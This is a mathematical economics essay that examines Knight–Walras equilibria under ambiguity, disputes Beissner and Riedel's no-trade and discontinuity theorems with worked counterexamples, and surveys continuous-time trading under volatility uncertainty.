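*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proves that if two people with positive consumption disagree about the probabilities, an allocation that is efficient by their own beliefs is inefficient under every true distribution. A restriction on trade can still leave one of them worse off. In one of the paper's examples, two people with logarithmic utility give the first of two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and they trade to consumption of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). An equal split is better for both only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, the person whose belief is closer to the truth is better off with the bet.

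### Does the restriction stop speculation or insurance?

It does both. A footnote in *Knight–Walras Equilibria* already concedes that preventing harmful speculation in this way also rules out some useful insurance.

Restricting trades to L blocks every pure bet, provided 𝒫 contains everyone's beliefs. Suppose everyone is fully insured and risk-averse, and the state price is the same in every state. Each person then accepts a trade only if they expect to gain from it under their own belief. A trade in L has the same mean under every prior in 𝒫, so everyone would have to expect a gain under one common prior, which is impossible. But if 𝒫 puts the chance of a wet year at exactly ½ while Ella believes it is 0.6 and Finn believes it is 0.4, they can still bet on a wet year.

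But membership in L depends only on the trade and the priors, not on why people want to trade. If 𝒫 contains every chance of success from 30 to 90 per cent, the investor's trade with the computer scientist has a disputed value, so the planner cannot fund her company. In economy A, Ella and Finn even agree on the odds. When people agree, the criteria of Gilboa and colleagues and of Brunnermeier and colleagues both reduce to ordinary Pareto efficiency, so the equilibrium is inefficient by either standard, and doubts about trade on conflicting beliefs give no reason to accept it.

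Neither criterion is clearly suited to people who are averse to ambiguity. Brunnermeier and colleagues leave such preferences out. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting definition may be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian. Suppose Carla and David rank plans by their lowest expected amount when p can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Each values their endowment at 0.467, so both gain by moving to (½, ½). Under any single prior, the changes in their expected amounts sum to zero, so no prior can justify the trade to two people who care only about expected amounts. Yet the trade is plainly a hedge, because it removes uncertainty from both plans.

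How much people lose by going without full insurance depends on what else they can do. Blume and colleagues simulate an economy in which two people's incomes alternate at random between 1/3 and 2/3 and always add up to 1. The true odds are equal, but each person may put the probability anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. With complete markets, people with less accurate beliefs gradually lose their wealth, and in the worst case one of them is only as well off as with a constant 0.468 units. If they can trade only a riskless bond, the worst case is 0.497, close to the 0.5 of full insurance. A bond pays the same in every state, so when state prices are equal, its value is the same under every prior. It works well here because people can save in good years and spend the savings in bad ones. Beissner and Riedel's economy has only one period, so people cannot save. With the same utility function, an income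 of 1/3 or 2/3 at equal odds is then worth only as much as a certain 0.444.

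## What do small and large amounts of uncertainty do to trade?

Beissner and Riedel also vary the size of the set 𝒫. They claim that when there is no aggregate uncertainty, even a tiny full-dimensional 𝒫 replaces full insurance with no trade. They also claim that trade ends in any economy once 𝒫 is large enough. The claim about small uncertainty is false under their own definition of equilibrium, and the claim about large uncertainty is true only for some preferences and endowments.

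### The argument for no trade

Carla has the endowment (1/3, 2/3) and David has (2/3, 1/3). The probability of state 1 lies between ½ − ε and ½ + ε, and both have maxmin preferences with this set of priors. If ε is zero, each consumes half a unit in both states. Beissner and Riedel argue that for every positive ε, however small, neither trades.

The proof relies on exact clearing, which, as we saw, implies that the value of every agent's trade has mean zero under every prior. If 𝒫 is also full-dimensional and state prices are positive, nobody can trade. With two states, any positive ε makes 𝒫 full-dimensional.

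The general theorem allows any number of agents and states. It assumes that the total endowment is constant, that at least one agent's endowment is uncertain, and that the sets 𝒫(ε) shrink continuously to a single prior P₀, which lies in their interior for every positive ε. The same argument then rules out trade for every positive ε. At ε = 0 every agent is fully insured, so the set of equilibria changes discontinuously there. Beissner and Riedel think this could have strong implications for asset-pricing models that assume known probabilities.

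This is hard to believe. At ε = 0.01 and equal state prices, a claim to either state costs 0.51 to buy and sells for 0.49, so Carla must give up about 1.04 units in state 2 for one unit in state 1. With logarithmic utility, she would give up two units even if she knew that the odds were equal, so a markup of 4 per cent should not stop her from trading.

The proof shows only that nobody trades if the market clears exactly. It does not check that keeping the endowments is anyone's best choice.

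### Carla and David still want to trade

Carla has less in state 1, so her worst prior is p = ½ + ε. Write R = (½ + ε)/(½ − ε) for the odds of state 1 under this prior, and k = u′(1/3)/u′(2/3) for the ratio of her marginal utilities, which is above 1 because she is risk-averse. At her endowment she would give up as many as R · k units in state 2 for one more unit in state 1. The market asks for

R · ψ₁/ψ₂

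units, because the prior she fears most is also the one that makes her purchase most expensive. The factor R cancels, and she wants to trade whenever ψ₁/ψ₂ < k. David wants to trade whenever ψ₂/ψ₁ is below his own ratio of marginal utilities, which is also above 1.

The two price ratios are reciprocals, so at least one is no greater than 1. At least one of the two agents therefore gains by trading away from the endowment, at every state price and every ε between 0 and ½. More uncertainty makes insurance more expensive, but it raises the price these agents will pay by the same factor.

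Keeping the endowments is therefore never an equilibrium, and exact clearing allows nothing else. Every equilibrium in this economy leaves a surplus, which the definition permits. At ψ = (1, 1), Carla chooses the constant amount c that satisfies

(½ + ε)(c − 1/3) + (½ − ε)(c − 2/3) = 0,

which gives c = ½ − ε/3. David chooses the same amount, so 2ε/3 is left over in each state. Both are fully insured. As ε falls to zero, their consumption rises smoothly to one half and the surplus disappears.

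This works for any number of agents and states, and for any shape of 𝒫, as long as the total endowment ē is constant and all agents have maxmin preferences over 𝒫. At ψ = 1, agent i consumes the lowest expected value of the endowment,

mᵢ = min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[eᵢ],

in every state. The agent can afford this plan, because 𝔼[mᵢ − eᵢ] = mᵢ − mᵢ = 0. To see that no affordable plan c is better, let P* be the prior at which eᵢ has its lowest mean. The budget constraint requires E_P*[c] ≤ mᵢ, so

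Uᵢ(c) ≤ E_P*[uᵢ(c)] ≤ uᵢ(E_P*[c]) ≤ uᵢ(mᵢ).

The amounts mᵢ add up to no more than ē, because the sum of the lowest means cannot exceed the mean of the sum. So the plans are feasible, and together with ψ = 1 they form a Knight–Walras equilibrium in which everyone is fully insured.

For instance, suppose three farmers each harvest 0.6 in a different state and 0.2 in the other two, and 𝒫 contains every distribution that gives each state a probability of at least 0.3. The lowest mean of each farmer's endowment is 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.32. Each farmer consumes 0.32 in every state, which leaves 0.04 unconsumed. If the three states were known to be equally likely, each farmer would consume 1/3.

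### Small uncertainty has small effects

Even if there is a well-behaved equilibrium for each ε, others may jump as ε changes. When there is a surplus in every state, a range of state prices can support an equilibrium. But all these equilibria approach full insurance as uncertainty disappears.

To prove this, let the sets 𝒫ₙ shrink to P₀, and take an equilibrium for each, with state prices that add up to one. Prices and plans are bounded, so some subsequence converges to a state price ψ and an allocation (cᵢ). This allocation is feasible, and each cᵢ is affordable under P₀. Suppose agent i could also afford a better plan d under P₀. Mixing d with a small weight on half the endowment gives a plan that is still better than cᵢ but costs strictly less than the endowment. For large n, this mixture is affordable at the sublinear prices and better than the plan agent i chose, a contradiction. The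 limit is therefore an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium for P₀.

Without aggregate uncertainty there is only one such equilibrium, in which state prices are equal and each agent consumes E_P₀[eᵢ] in every state. All Knight–Walras equilibria converge to it as ε goes to 0, so the set of equilibria is continuous at ε = 0, which contradicts the theorem. The argument also applies to agents who maximise expected utility with the prior P₀.

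In Carla and David's economy with logarithmic maxmin utility, the range of equilibrium ratios ψ₁/ψ₂ narrows as ε falls. With ε = 0.1, there is an equilibrium for every ratio from about 0.80 to 1.24. With ε = 0.01, the range is about 0.97 to 1.03.

Adding exact clearing to the definition would not fix the theorem. If keeping the endowments were an equilibrium for arbitrarily small ε, it would also be the limit as ε goes to zero, so the endowments would be constant plans, which the theorem assumes they are not. So for small ε the economy would have no equilibrium, and the existence theorem would fail.

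The claim dates from *Knight–Walras Equilibria*. Beissner and Riedel call Arrow–Debreu equilibria "non-robust" to Knightian uncertainty in the abstract of their published article, and Riedel repeated the discontinuity theorem in his 2025 lectures.

### When people trust a single prior

Maxmin agents are unusually willing to buy insurance at a high price, because the priors that make it expensive are also the worst ones for them. Suppose instead that Carla and David both maximise expected logarithmic utility under the single prior p = ½, while market prices still depend on every p from ½ − ε to ½ + ε.

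At ψ = (1, 1), Carla pays ½ + ε for a unit in state 1 and receives ½ − ε for a unit in state 2. Her endowment is worth ½ − ε/3 at these prices, and she spends half of that on each state:

c₁ = (½ − ε/3)/(1 + 2ε) and c₂ = (½ − ε/3)/(1 − 2ε).

At her endowment she would give up at most two units in state 2 for one in state 1, so she stops trading when R reaches 2, at ε = 1/6. David does the same with the states reversed. The last column of the table measures utility in certainty equivalents and shows how much of the gain from equal full insurance the market achieves.

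| ε | Buying and selling price of a claim | Carla's consumption | Left over in each state | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.51 and 0.49 | (0.487, 0.507) | 0.006 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.45 | (0.439, 0.537) | 0.024 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | (0.389, 0.583) | 0.028 | 17% |
| 1/6 | 0.67 and 0.33 | (0.333, 0.667) | 0 | 0% |

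At ε = 0.1, for example, each trader buys 1/18 of a unit in one state and sells 1/12 in the other, which leaves a surplus of 1/36 of a unit in each state. The surplus is largest at intermediate levels of uncertainty because it requires both a spread and some trade.

Other state prices do not end trade at a smaller ε. Carla refuses to trade only if R · ψ₁/ψ₂ ≥ 2, and David only if R · ψ₂/ψ₁ ≥ 2. Multiplying the two conditions gives R² ≥ 4, which fails when ε is below 1/6, so Carla and David cannot both refuse at any state prices.

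Trade thus fades out quickly as uncertainty grows, though without a jump. Uncertainty of five percentage points on either side of ½ already destroys half the gain from insurance, so Beissner and Riedel are right that modest uncertainty about prices can do considerable damage.

In the intermediate case, agents are cautious, but less so than the market. Suppose Carla and David have maxmin preferences with a narrower range of priors, from 0.45 to 0.55. They would give up to 2 · 0.55/0.45 ≈ 2.44 units for one. No trade becomes an equilibrium when R reaches this level, at ε ≈ 0.21. Trade stops because of the gap between the market's caution and the agents' own.

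### Does very large uncertainty end trade?

Beissner and Riedel state that when agents have maxmin preferences over a set of priors 𝒫, there is a set so large that the endowments are the only equilibrium allocation if 𝒫 is that set or any larger one. The theorem requires no assumption about the total endowment.

Carla and David are a counterexample, because with maxmin preferences they trade at every ε below ½, and Carla sells more as uncertainty increases. As ε approaches ½, each consumes close to 1/3 in both states, the smaller of their two original amounts, and nearly a third of the good is left over. At ε = 0.49 and ψ = (1, 1), Carla gives up 0.33 units in state 2 and receives 0.0033 units in state 1. She accepts this because state 2 has a probability of only 1 per cent under her worst prior.

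The proof relies on the false assumption that enlarging the set of priors 𝒫 can only shrink the set of plans an agent likes at least as well as the endowment, so that a belief which supported the endowment before still supports it. A larger 𝒫 also makes an uncertain endowment less attractive. With logarithmic utility and known equal odds, Carla prefers her endowment to 0.46 units for certain. When p can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, she prefers the certain amount.

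The theorem also gives a formula for the state prices that support no trade, based on each agent's worst priors under the enlarged set. No state price satisfies this formula in this economy. The theorem therefore implies that Carla and David's economy has no equilibrium, although Beissner and Riedel's existence theorem guarantees one.

The conclusion does hold for some maxmin agents. Suppose two farmers have endowments of (8, 3) and (4, 3) sacks in a wet and a dry year, with logarithmic utility and p between ½ − ε and ½ + ε. Both have less grain in a dry year, so they share the same worst prior, p = ½ − ε. The richer farmer would like more dry-year grain and buys it only if

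ψ_dry/ψ_wet < 8/3.

The other farmer would have to sell dry-year grain for wet-year grain. Here the market charges for a high p while the farmer fears a low one, so R appears twice, and this farmer trades only if

ψ_dry/ψ_wet > R² · 4/3.

Both conditions can hold only if R² < 2. Once p ranges from about 0.414 to 0.586, the farmers keep their endowments.

With two states and two maxmin agents, enough uncertainty therefore ends trade if both agents have less in the same state. If each has less in a different state, as Carla and David do, trade continues under any amount of uncertainty short of the full set of distributions.

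Large uncertainty also makes no trade an equilibrium when beliefs stay fixed as 𝒫 grows. For agents who maximise expected utility, it is enough that 𝒫 contains every agent's subjective belief at the endowment. Each of these beliefs is then an effective pricing measure for no trade at ψ = 1, so every agent's best choice is to keep their endowment. Carla's subjective belief assigns probability 2/3 to state 1 and David's assigns it 1/3, which again gives the threshold ε = 1/6.

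Beissner and Riedel state in a lemma that if keeping the endowments is an equilibrium, no other equilibrium allocation exists. The proof assumes that the endowment is the best choice at any other equilibrium's state price ψ′, but this is known only for the original ψ. The lemma's conclusion still holds in Carla and David's economy with expected utility. When R is at least 2, no state price makes both of them willing to buy insurance, and neither can buy it without the other. With more states, another argument would be needed to rule out equilibria with a surplus.

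### Staying out of the market at linear prices

Economists had already used ambiguity to explain why people don't trade, but through their preferences instead of through prices. Beissner and Riedel suggest that their no-trade result might be seen as an equilibrium version of a 1992 result by James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, who showed that an ambiguity-averse investor may refuse both to buy and to sell an asset over a range of prices.

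Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, illustrate the mechanism with an asset that will be worth either 1 or −1. A risk-neutral investor may buy or sell up to one unit at a known price. If the investor is sure that the chance of 1 is β, the asset is worth 2β − 1 to them, and they trade at any other price. If the investor instead has maxmin preferences and β can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, they buy only below −0.2 and sell only above 0.2. They do nothing at prices in between, which economists call portfolio inertia.

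Smooth ambiguity preferences have no such range of prices without trade. Suppose the investor gives equal weight to β = ¼ and β = ¾, and has a constant coefficient of ambiguity aversion of 2. At a price of −0.1, this investor buys about a fifth of a unit, whereas an ambiguity-neutral investor would buy a whole unit. A maxmin investor with the same two priors would not trade at any price between −0.5 and 0.5.

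Inertia depends on the investor's initial position. In *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (Anthropelos and Schneider, 2022), an investor weighs the worst case and the best case over a set of distributions close to a reference distribution. If the investor starts with riskless wealth and puts more weight on the worst case than on the best, holding none of the asset is optimal over an interval of prices. For example, suppose the asset pays 1.1 or 0.9, each with probability between 0.45 and 0.55. An investor who considers only the worst case then holds none of it at prices from 0.99 to 1.01.

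An investor who already owns the asset instead sells the entire holding at any price in that interval. An uncertain endowment gives people a reason to trade until their wealth is certain, and inertia then keeps them there. If the endowment carries uncertainty that the asset cannot remove, the interval shrinks to a single price, because the investor's wealth is not certain to begin with.

The comparison with Dow and Werlang is therefore misleading. Carla and David start with uncertain endowments, so their ambiguity aversion makes them trade. Under linear prices, it leads them to insure fully and to stay fully insured over a range of prices. De Castro and Chateauneuf's result that ambiguity aversion reduces trade also assumes unambiguous endowments.

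Sujoy Mukerji and Jean-Marc Tallon found in 2001 that trade can break down in equilibrium even when people have risks to share. The assets in their model carry ambiguous risks of their own, unrelated to anybody's endowment. Anyone who buys such an asset as insurance takes on this extra uncertainty, so sufficiently ambiguity-averse people may not buy it. They then go uninsured even though prices are linear, because no contract offers the insurance without the extra uncertainty. In Beissner and Riedel's economy, every contingent plan is available, so only its price can keep people from buying it.

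Anthropelos and Schneider also study equilibrium in markets where one investor can hold an asset only if another has sold it. If investors start with certain wealth and have identical or sufficiently similar beliefs, the efficient outcome is no trade, since they have nothing to insure. Trade can still occur if investors differ enough in their attitudes to ambiguity. An investor who likes ambiguity always wants to hold some position, long or short, whatever the price.

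Greinecker and Kuzmics question whether ambiguity aversion can explain missing trade at all. In the usual models, investors know the price when they decide. In practice they can place limit orders, which specify in advance how much to buy or sell at each possible price. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and reveals nothing about the asset's value. The maxmin investor with β between 0.4 and 0.6 might place an order that does nothing between −0.2 and 0.2. Compare this with an order that buys one unit at any price below zero and sells one at any price above zero. The two orders differ only in the middle range, where the second buys with probability 0.1 at an average price of −0.1 and sells with the same probability at an average price of 0.1. If the asset turns out to be worth x, the difference in expected profit is

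0.1 · (x + 0.1) + 0.1 · (0.1 − x) = 0.02.

The value x cancels, so the second order is better whatever the asset is worth. This is Raiffa's coin toss again, except that the random price determines which side of the bet the investor takes. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version that covers maxmin, smooth, variational and Bewley preferences, and prices that carry information. Any limit order that an investor with such preferences would choose could also be chosen by an expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk.

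The argument requires investors to commit before they see the price. An investor who reconsiders afterwards may want to cancel the order, and the old range of prices without trade can return. Expected-utility maximisers may also stay out of the market at every price if they believe the price always equals the asset's expected value.

Limit orders do not weaken the argument that trade can be missing under sublinear prices. Carla maximises expected utility with a single prior, yet she refuses to trade when ε is 1/6 or more because the spread between buying and selling prices leaves her with nothing to gain.

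## What changes in continuous time and with infinitely many states?

So far, we have assumed that people settle all their trades on one date, in a market that prices every contingent plan. Real markets offer far fewer contracts but reopen constantly. When the probabilities are known, repeated trading in a few assets can replace the missing contracts with an equally efficient outcome, but this usually fails if nobody knows how volatile the assets are.

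### How a few assets can replace every contingent plan

Suppose an asset's price starts at zero and rises or falls by 1 in each of two periods. There are four possible paths, so an Arrow–Debreu market needs four claims, one for each. Trading just the asset and a riskless bond with zero interest can produce all four. For example, to produce a claim that pays 1 only if the price rises twice, a trader starts with ¼ in bonds and ¼ of a unit of the asset. If the price rises, the trader has ½ and increases the holding to ½ a unit, which leaves 1 after a second rise and 0 after a fall. If the price falls first, the trader has nothing and stops trading.

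Economists call an equilibrium of such a market a Radner equilibrium. In the version with consumption only at a final date T, it consists of a spot price ψ for grain, a consumption plan for each agent, and a trading strategy that pays for the plan:

ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ) = agent i's gains from trading the assets.

Everyone chooses the best plan they can finance in this way, and the markets for grain and the assets clear. A market is dynamically complete if trading can finance every contingent plan.

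In continuous time the standard model of a price is Brownian motion, B, whose changes are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Each continuous path is a state, so there are infinitely many. Even so, by the martingale representation theorem, every payoff X with finite variance that depends only on the path of B satisfies

X = E_P[X] + ∫₀ᵀ θ_t dB_t,

where θ_t is the number of units held at time t and the integral is the total trading gain. Duffie and Huang used this in 1985 to turn Arrow–Debreu equilibria into Radner equilibria. In an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium, the value ξᵢ of each agent's net trade has mean zero, so it consists entirely of trading gains. The ξᵢ add up to zero, so the agents' asset positions offset each other. Nobody can do better by trading differently, because trading gains have mean zero and anything they finance was already affordable in the Arrow–Debreu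 market. With d independent Brownian motions, d assets and a bond are enough.

Duffie and Huang could choose their assets freely. When assets pay out in goods, however, equilibrium determines their prices, and two prices might move in lockstep, leaving the market incomplete. Riedel explains that several authors have ruled this out for economies described by analytic functions (those that a power series represents near every point). Asset prices are then analytic too, and if the final payoffs are independent, the prices cannot move in lockstep over any interval of time. In his January 2025 lectures, Riedel still listed as an open question whether an equilibrium exists in continuous time when there are too few such assets to complete the market.

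### When nobody knows how far prices move

The difficulty already appears with a single period and four states. Suppose the asset's price moves by x, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and traders know only that the expected move is zero. The set 𝒫 then contains every distribution over these four moves with mean zero. Holding a bonds and θ units of the asset pays a + θx, so traders can reach only a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional payoff space.

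By the earlier formula, the payoffs that are ambiguity-free in mean also form a set of dimension 4 − 2 = 2, since 𝒫 has dimension two. Every payoff a + θx is ambiguity-free in mean, so the two sets are the same. Trading can therefore reach a payoff exactly when all priors agree on its mean.

The priors in this example also give positive probability to different moves. One gives probability ½ to each of the moves 1 and −1, and another gives probability ½ to each of 2 and −2. This violates the fifth axiom, which excludes priors that give a state zero probability.

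In continuous time, the volatility σ may lie anywhere between σ_min and σ_max and may change at any moment in response to the path so far. The set 𝒫 contains every probability law under which B is a martingale with volatility in this range. Shige Peng developed the theory of such a process, which he called G-Brownian motion. Each path determines its quadratic variation ⟨B⟩_T, the limit of the sum of squared price changes over ever shorter intervals. Under a constant volatility of 0.2, ⟨B⟩_T is certain to be 0.04T, while under a constant volatility of 0.3 it is certain to be 0.09T, so the two laws have no possible paths in common. Statements therefore have to hold quasi-surely, meaning that every law in 𝒫 gives them probability one.

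### The extra term

In the four-state example, the payoff x² is 1 after a small move and 4 after a large one. Its highest expected value is 4. A seller who receives 4 can always deliver the payoff but has 3 left over after a small move. No cheaper portfolio can always cover the payoff, because it would have to provide 4 whether the price rises or falls by 2.

Soner, Touzi and Zhang proved the general version for uncertain volatility in 2011. For every payoff X with suitably bounded variance,

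X = 𝔼[X] + ∫₀ᵀ θ_t dB_t − K_T,

where the process K starts at zero and never falls. A seller who charges 𝔼[X] and follows the strategy θ can always deliver X and has K_T left over. For X = B_T², the strategy is to hold 2B_t units, and

K_T = σ_max²T − ⟨B⟩_T.

If T = 1 and volatility lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the seller charges 0.16. If volatility turns out to be 0.2 throughout, the seller has 0.12 left over.

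For well-behaved functions of the final price, K grows at the rate

½ · (max over σ of σ²Γ − σ_t²Γ),

where σ_t is the actual volatility and Γ is the second derivative of the payoff's current value with respect to the asset price. The seller sets aside enough for high volatility when Γ is positive and for low volatility when it is negative. Riedel and Beissner (2014), in *Non-Implementability of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria by Continuous Trading under Knightian Uncertainty*, mention that it was still an open problem whether an explicit formula of this kind exists for every payoff.

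The extra term K_T disappears exactly when the payoff X is ambiguity-free in mean. Trading gains have mean zero under every law, so E_P[X] = 𝔼[X] − E_P[K_T]. If X has the same mean under every law, then K_T has mean zero under every law. Since K_T is never negative, it is zero quasi-surely.

Checking this for constant volatilities is not enough. The payoff B_T³ has mean zero under every constant volatility because gains and losses are symmetric, but its mean is positive under a law where volatility is high when the price is positive and low when it is negative.

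### Why trading fails to reproduce efficient outcomes

*Non–Implementability of Arrow–Debreu Equilibria by Continuous Trading under Volatility Uncertainty* (Beissner and Riedel, 2018) applies this to a whole economy. The agents are risk-averse, consume only at date T, and have maxmin preferences over all of 𝒫. Individual endowments may be ambiguous, but the total endowment has the same distribution under every law, so a good market could free everyone from ambiguity. The Arrow–Debreu prices in this economy are linear, and uncertainty affects them only through preferences.

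Finding an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium is straightforward. Take any law P in 𝒫 and compute an equilibrium among expected-utility agents who all believe P. Each agent's consumption then depends only on the total endowment, so its distribution is also the same under every law. For any plan d that the agent can afford instead of c,

U(d) ≤ E_P[u(d)] ≤ E_P[u(c)] = U(c),

so c is also the best choice for the maxmin agent. Every law in 𝒫 produces such an equilibrium, so prices are indeterminate, as they were for Carla and David with maxmin preferences and linear prices.

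The main theorem states that an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium with state price ψ is also a Radner equilibrium with spot price ψ exactly when the value ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ) of every agent's net trade is ambiguity-free in mean. The condition is necessary because trading gains have mean zero under every law. It is sufficient because it makes the extra term vanish, so Duffie and Huang's argument applies. With finitely many states, an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium remains an equilibrium under the same condition when prices become sublinear.

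In the four-state example, suppose Carla has ½ + x/8 units of grain and David has ½ − x/8. Carla sells an eighth of a unit of the asset to David, and both consume ½ in every state. Suppose instead that Carla has ¾ after a small move and ¼ after a large one, while David has the reverse. The asset pays according to the direction of the move, so any position in it only adds a gamble. With ψ = 1, keeping the endowments is a Radner equilibrium. Under each person's worst prior, the move is certain to be the size that leaves them with ¼, so they value their endowment at only ¼, although an Arrow–Debreu market could give both ½.

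Beissner and Riedel give a continuous-time example with two people who have logarithmic utility and a constant total endowment of 1. One person's endowment is exp(B₁), limited to between ½ and ¾. Its expected value is about 0.745 if volatility is 0.2 and 0.718 if volatility is 0.4, so trading the asset at a constant spot price cannot produce full insurance.

If volatility follows a known random process, adding a suitable option on volatility usually completes the market. According to Beissner and Riedel, completing the market this way is usually impossible under Knightian uncertainty. In the four-state example, adding an asset that pays x² would let Carla and David insure each other, but still no portfolio would pay x³.

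Uncertainty about an asset's average growth is less harmful, because the same events are then impossible under every law. Beissner and Riedel expect Duffie and Huang's result to carry over to that case, though they knew of no formal treatment. They add that Epstein and Ji's model of ambiguous volatility treats the whole economy as a single agent, which is hard to justify if people differ and the market does not share risks efficiently.

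### How often does it fail?

Endowments in this model form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no useful notion of volume. Beissner and Riedel instead use shyness, a concept that Anderson and Zame brought into economics. Roughly, a set is shy if there is a direction, or a finite number of them, along which every translate of the set has zero length or volume. They prove that when the total endowment is constant, the economies whose efficient equilibria can be reproduced by trading form a shy set.

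The key step uses the subspace of plans that are ambiguity-free in mean, which does not contain the quadratic variation ⟨B⟩_T. For any plan X, the plan X + a · ⟨B⟩_T is in this subspace for at most one value of a. If it were there for two values, the difference between the two plans would be a nonzero multiple of ⟨B⟩_T, so ⟨B⟩_T would be in the subspace too.

However, this proof has the same weakness as the proof of the finite-state inefficiency theorem. It covers only the case where ψ is constant, in which endowments must themselves be ambiguity-free in mean. But other pairs of prior and ψ can give the same linear prices.

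The four-state example shows why this matters. Suppose Carla has the following endowment and David has the rest of a total of 1.

| Price move | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's endowment | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gain on 0.1 units of the asset | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Spot price of grain | 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Grain bought with the gain | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Carla's consumption | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

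The expected value of Carla's endowment is ½ if rises and falls are equally likely, but about 0.467 if the price falls by 2 with probability ⅓ and rises by 1 with probability ⅔, so she could not insure fully if the spot price were constant. She can here because grain is cheaper after small moves, so a small trading gain buys more of it. Small changes to the endowments do not prevent this, so in the four-state economy with two people, trading can reproduce an efficient outcome for a set of endowments with positive volume.

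Individual exceptions of this kind also exist in continuous time, with a spot price that depends on ⟨B⟩_T. They leave a gap in the proof but do not refute the theorem. An exception requires a single ψ to convert everyone's net trades into trading gains on every possible path. This is a much stronger requirement than in a four-state economy, so the exceptions may still form a shy set.

### Which prices are continuous?

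When a single law P is known, every continuous linear price has the form E_P[ψX]. Beißner (2012), in *Coherent Price Systems and Uncertainty-Neutral Valuation*, extends this to a set 𝒫 of laws that differ on which events are possible. Every continuous linear price then has the form E_P[ρX] for some law P in 𝒫 and some density ρ. Beissner and Denis study the same question in *Duality and General Equilibrium Theory under Knightian Uncertainty*, where they construct the space of plans in three equivalent ways and describe all of its linear prices.

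The plans in these spaces must be quasi-continuous, meaning that they are continuous functions of the path once we leave out a set of paths whose probability is as small as we like under all laws at once. Every measurable payoff has this property under a single law, but with many laws it has to be assumed.

Beißner argues that linear prices are not enough to exclude arbitrage. Consider a claim that pays the distance between ⟨B⟩_T and 0.04T. If the market prices claims under the law with constant volatility 0.2, this claim is free, yet it pays out if volatility is 0.3. Beißner therefore uses prices of the form

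Ψ(X) = sup over P in A of E_P[Z_P X],

where A is a set of laws and each law has its own density Z_P. Knight–Walras prices are more restrictive because they use the same ψ for every prior.

The argument excludes prices based on one volatility but not those based on a mixture. Since 𝒫 is compact, it contains a dense sequence of laws P₁, P₂, …. The mean of a quasi-continuous payoff varies continuously with the law, so a nonnegative payoff with a positive mean under some law in 𝒫 also has a positive mean under some Pₙ. It therefore has a positive mean under the mixture that gives each Pₙ the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and a linear price based on this mixture gives it a positive value. Since linear prices can also avoid free gains in this space, the case for sublinear prices here depends on wanting to be cautious about the law.

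Beißner also lets the set of claims that people can reach by trading depend on the probability law, and each set has its own linear price. The market then has to combine these prices, for example by averaging two of them and taking the higher of that average and a third price. By the main theorem, some agent with convex, continuous preferences who always wants more could be in equilibrium at the combined price exactly when that price extends to a strictly positive price Ψ on all plans.

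The term "uncertainty-neutral" comes from an analogy with risk-neutral pricing, which changes the probabilities until traded assets have no expected gain. Beißner changes every law in the set and requires the asset to have no expected gain under any of the new laws. Suppose the asset's price is B_t + μ⟨B⟩_t, so that it grows faster when volatility is higher. The density

Z = exp(−μB_T − ½μ²⟨B⟩_T)

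removes this growth under every law in 𝒫, and the resulting price is Ψ(X) = 𝔼[ZX]. This has exactly the form of a Knight–Walras price with ψ = Z.

Existence of equilibrium is harder to prove. Beissner and Riedel prove it only when the total endowment is unambiguous, because the usual theorems for infinitely many goods do not cover quasi-continuous plans. Beißner (2013), in *Radner Equilibria under Ambiguous Volatility*, proves it for agents with different variational preferences and reproduces the allocations by continuous trading. This is consistent with the later non-implementability result, because only claims that are ambiguity-free in mean are marketed in the 2013 paper. Both existence results concern linear prices. The existence proof for sublinear prices does not carry over directly, because it requires the set of capped consumption plans to be compact, and this fails with infinitely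 many states.

### Markets without a common probability

Burzoni and colleagues replace a shared prior or set of priors with a common order of contracts. For instance, everyone may agree that one contract is at least as good as another if it pays at least as much in every state. This order usually leaves many pairs unranked. They define an arbitrage as a trade that costs nothing and is at least as good as some desirable contract.

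A market is viable if we can imagine a group of agents who all respect the common order, where no agent wants to trade at the given prices and every desirable contract appeals to at least one agent. Viability is equivalent to the absence of arbitrage only if the market is also free of arbitrage that traders can only approach in the limit.

Viability excludes ordinary arbitrage because, if a free trade were at least as good as a desirable contract, the agent who wants that contract would also want the trade. The proof of the converse uses the lowest cost at which trading can cover a payoff. Without arbitrage, this cost is the highest value of the payoff over a set of linear valuations, none of which gives any available trade a positive value. Each valuation then describes a risk-neutral agent who is content not to trade. Because every desirable contract has a positive covering cost, at least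 one of these agents wants it.

Testing for equilibrium with a single agent does not always rule out free gains. Suppose an agent ranks plans only by their worst state, and a free contract pays 1 in every state except that one. The agent gains nothing from the contract, so the market would appear to be in equilibrium despite the free gain.

A single probability may not be enough either. Suppose the state ω can be any number between 0 and 1, the interest rate is zero, and an asset that costs 1 pays 2ω. A claim that pays 1 only if ω is exactly ¾ costs at most ⅔, because ⅔ of a unit of the asset pays at least as much in every state. There is such a claim for every point between 0 and 1, and each is desirable under the common order. But no probability distribution can give positive weight to uncountably many points. Giving every such claim a positive value therefore requires a sublinear price,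 the highest expected value over all distributions consistent with the asset's price. The mixture that worked for quasi-continuous payoffs fails here because these claims jump at a single point.

These sublinear prices differ in meaning from those in a Knight–Walras equilibrium. In a market without frictions, the traded assets have linear prices and no spread. The sublinear value is only an upper bound on what an untraded claim could cost without creating arbitrage, and nobody has to pay it. Viability also doesn't show that an equilibrium exists for a given group of agents, because in the theorem we can choose the agents to fit the prices.

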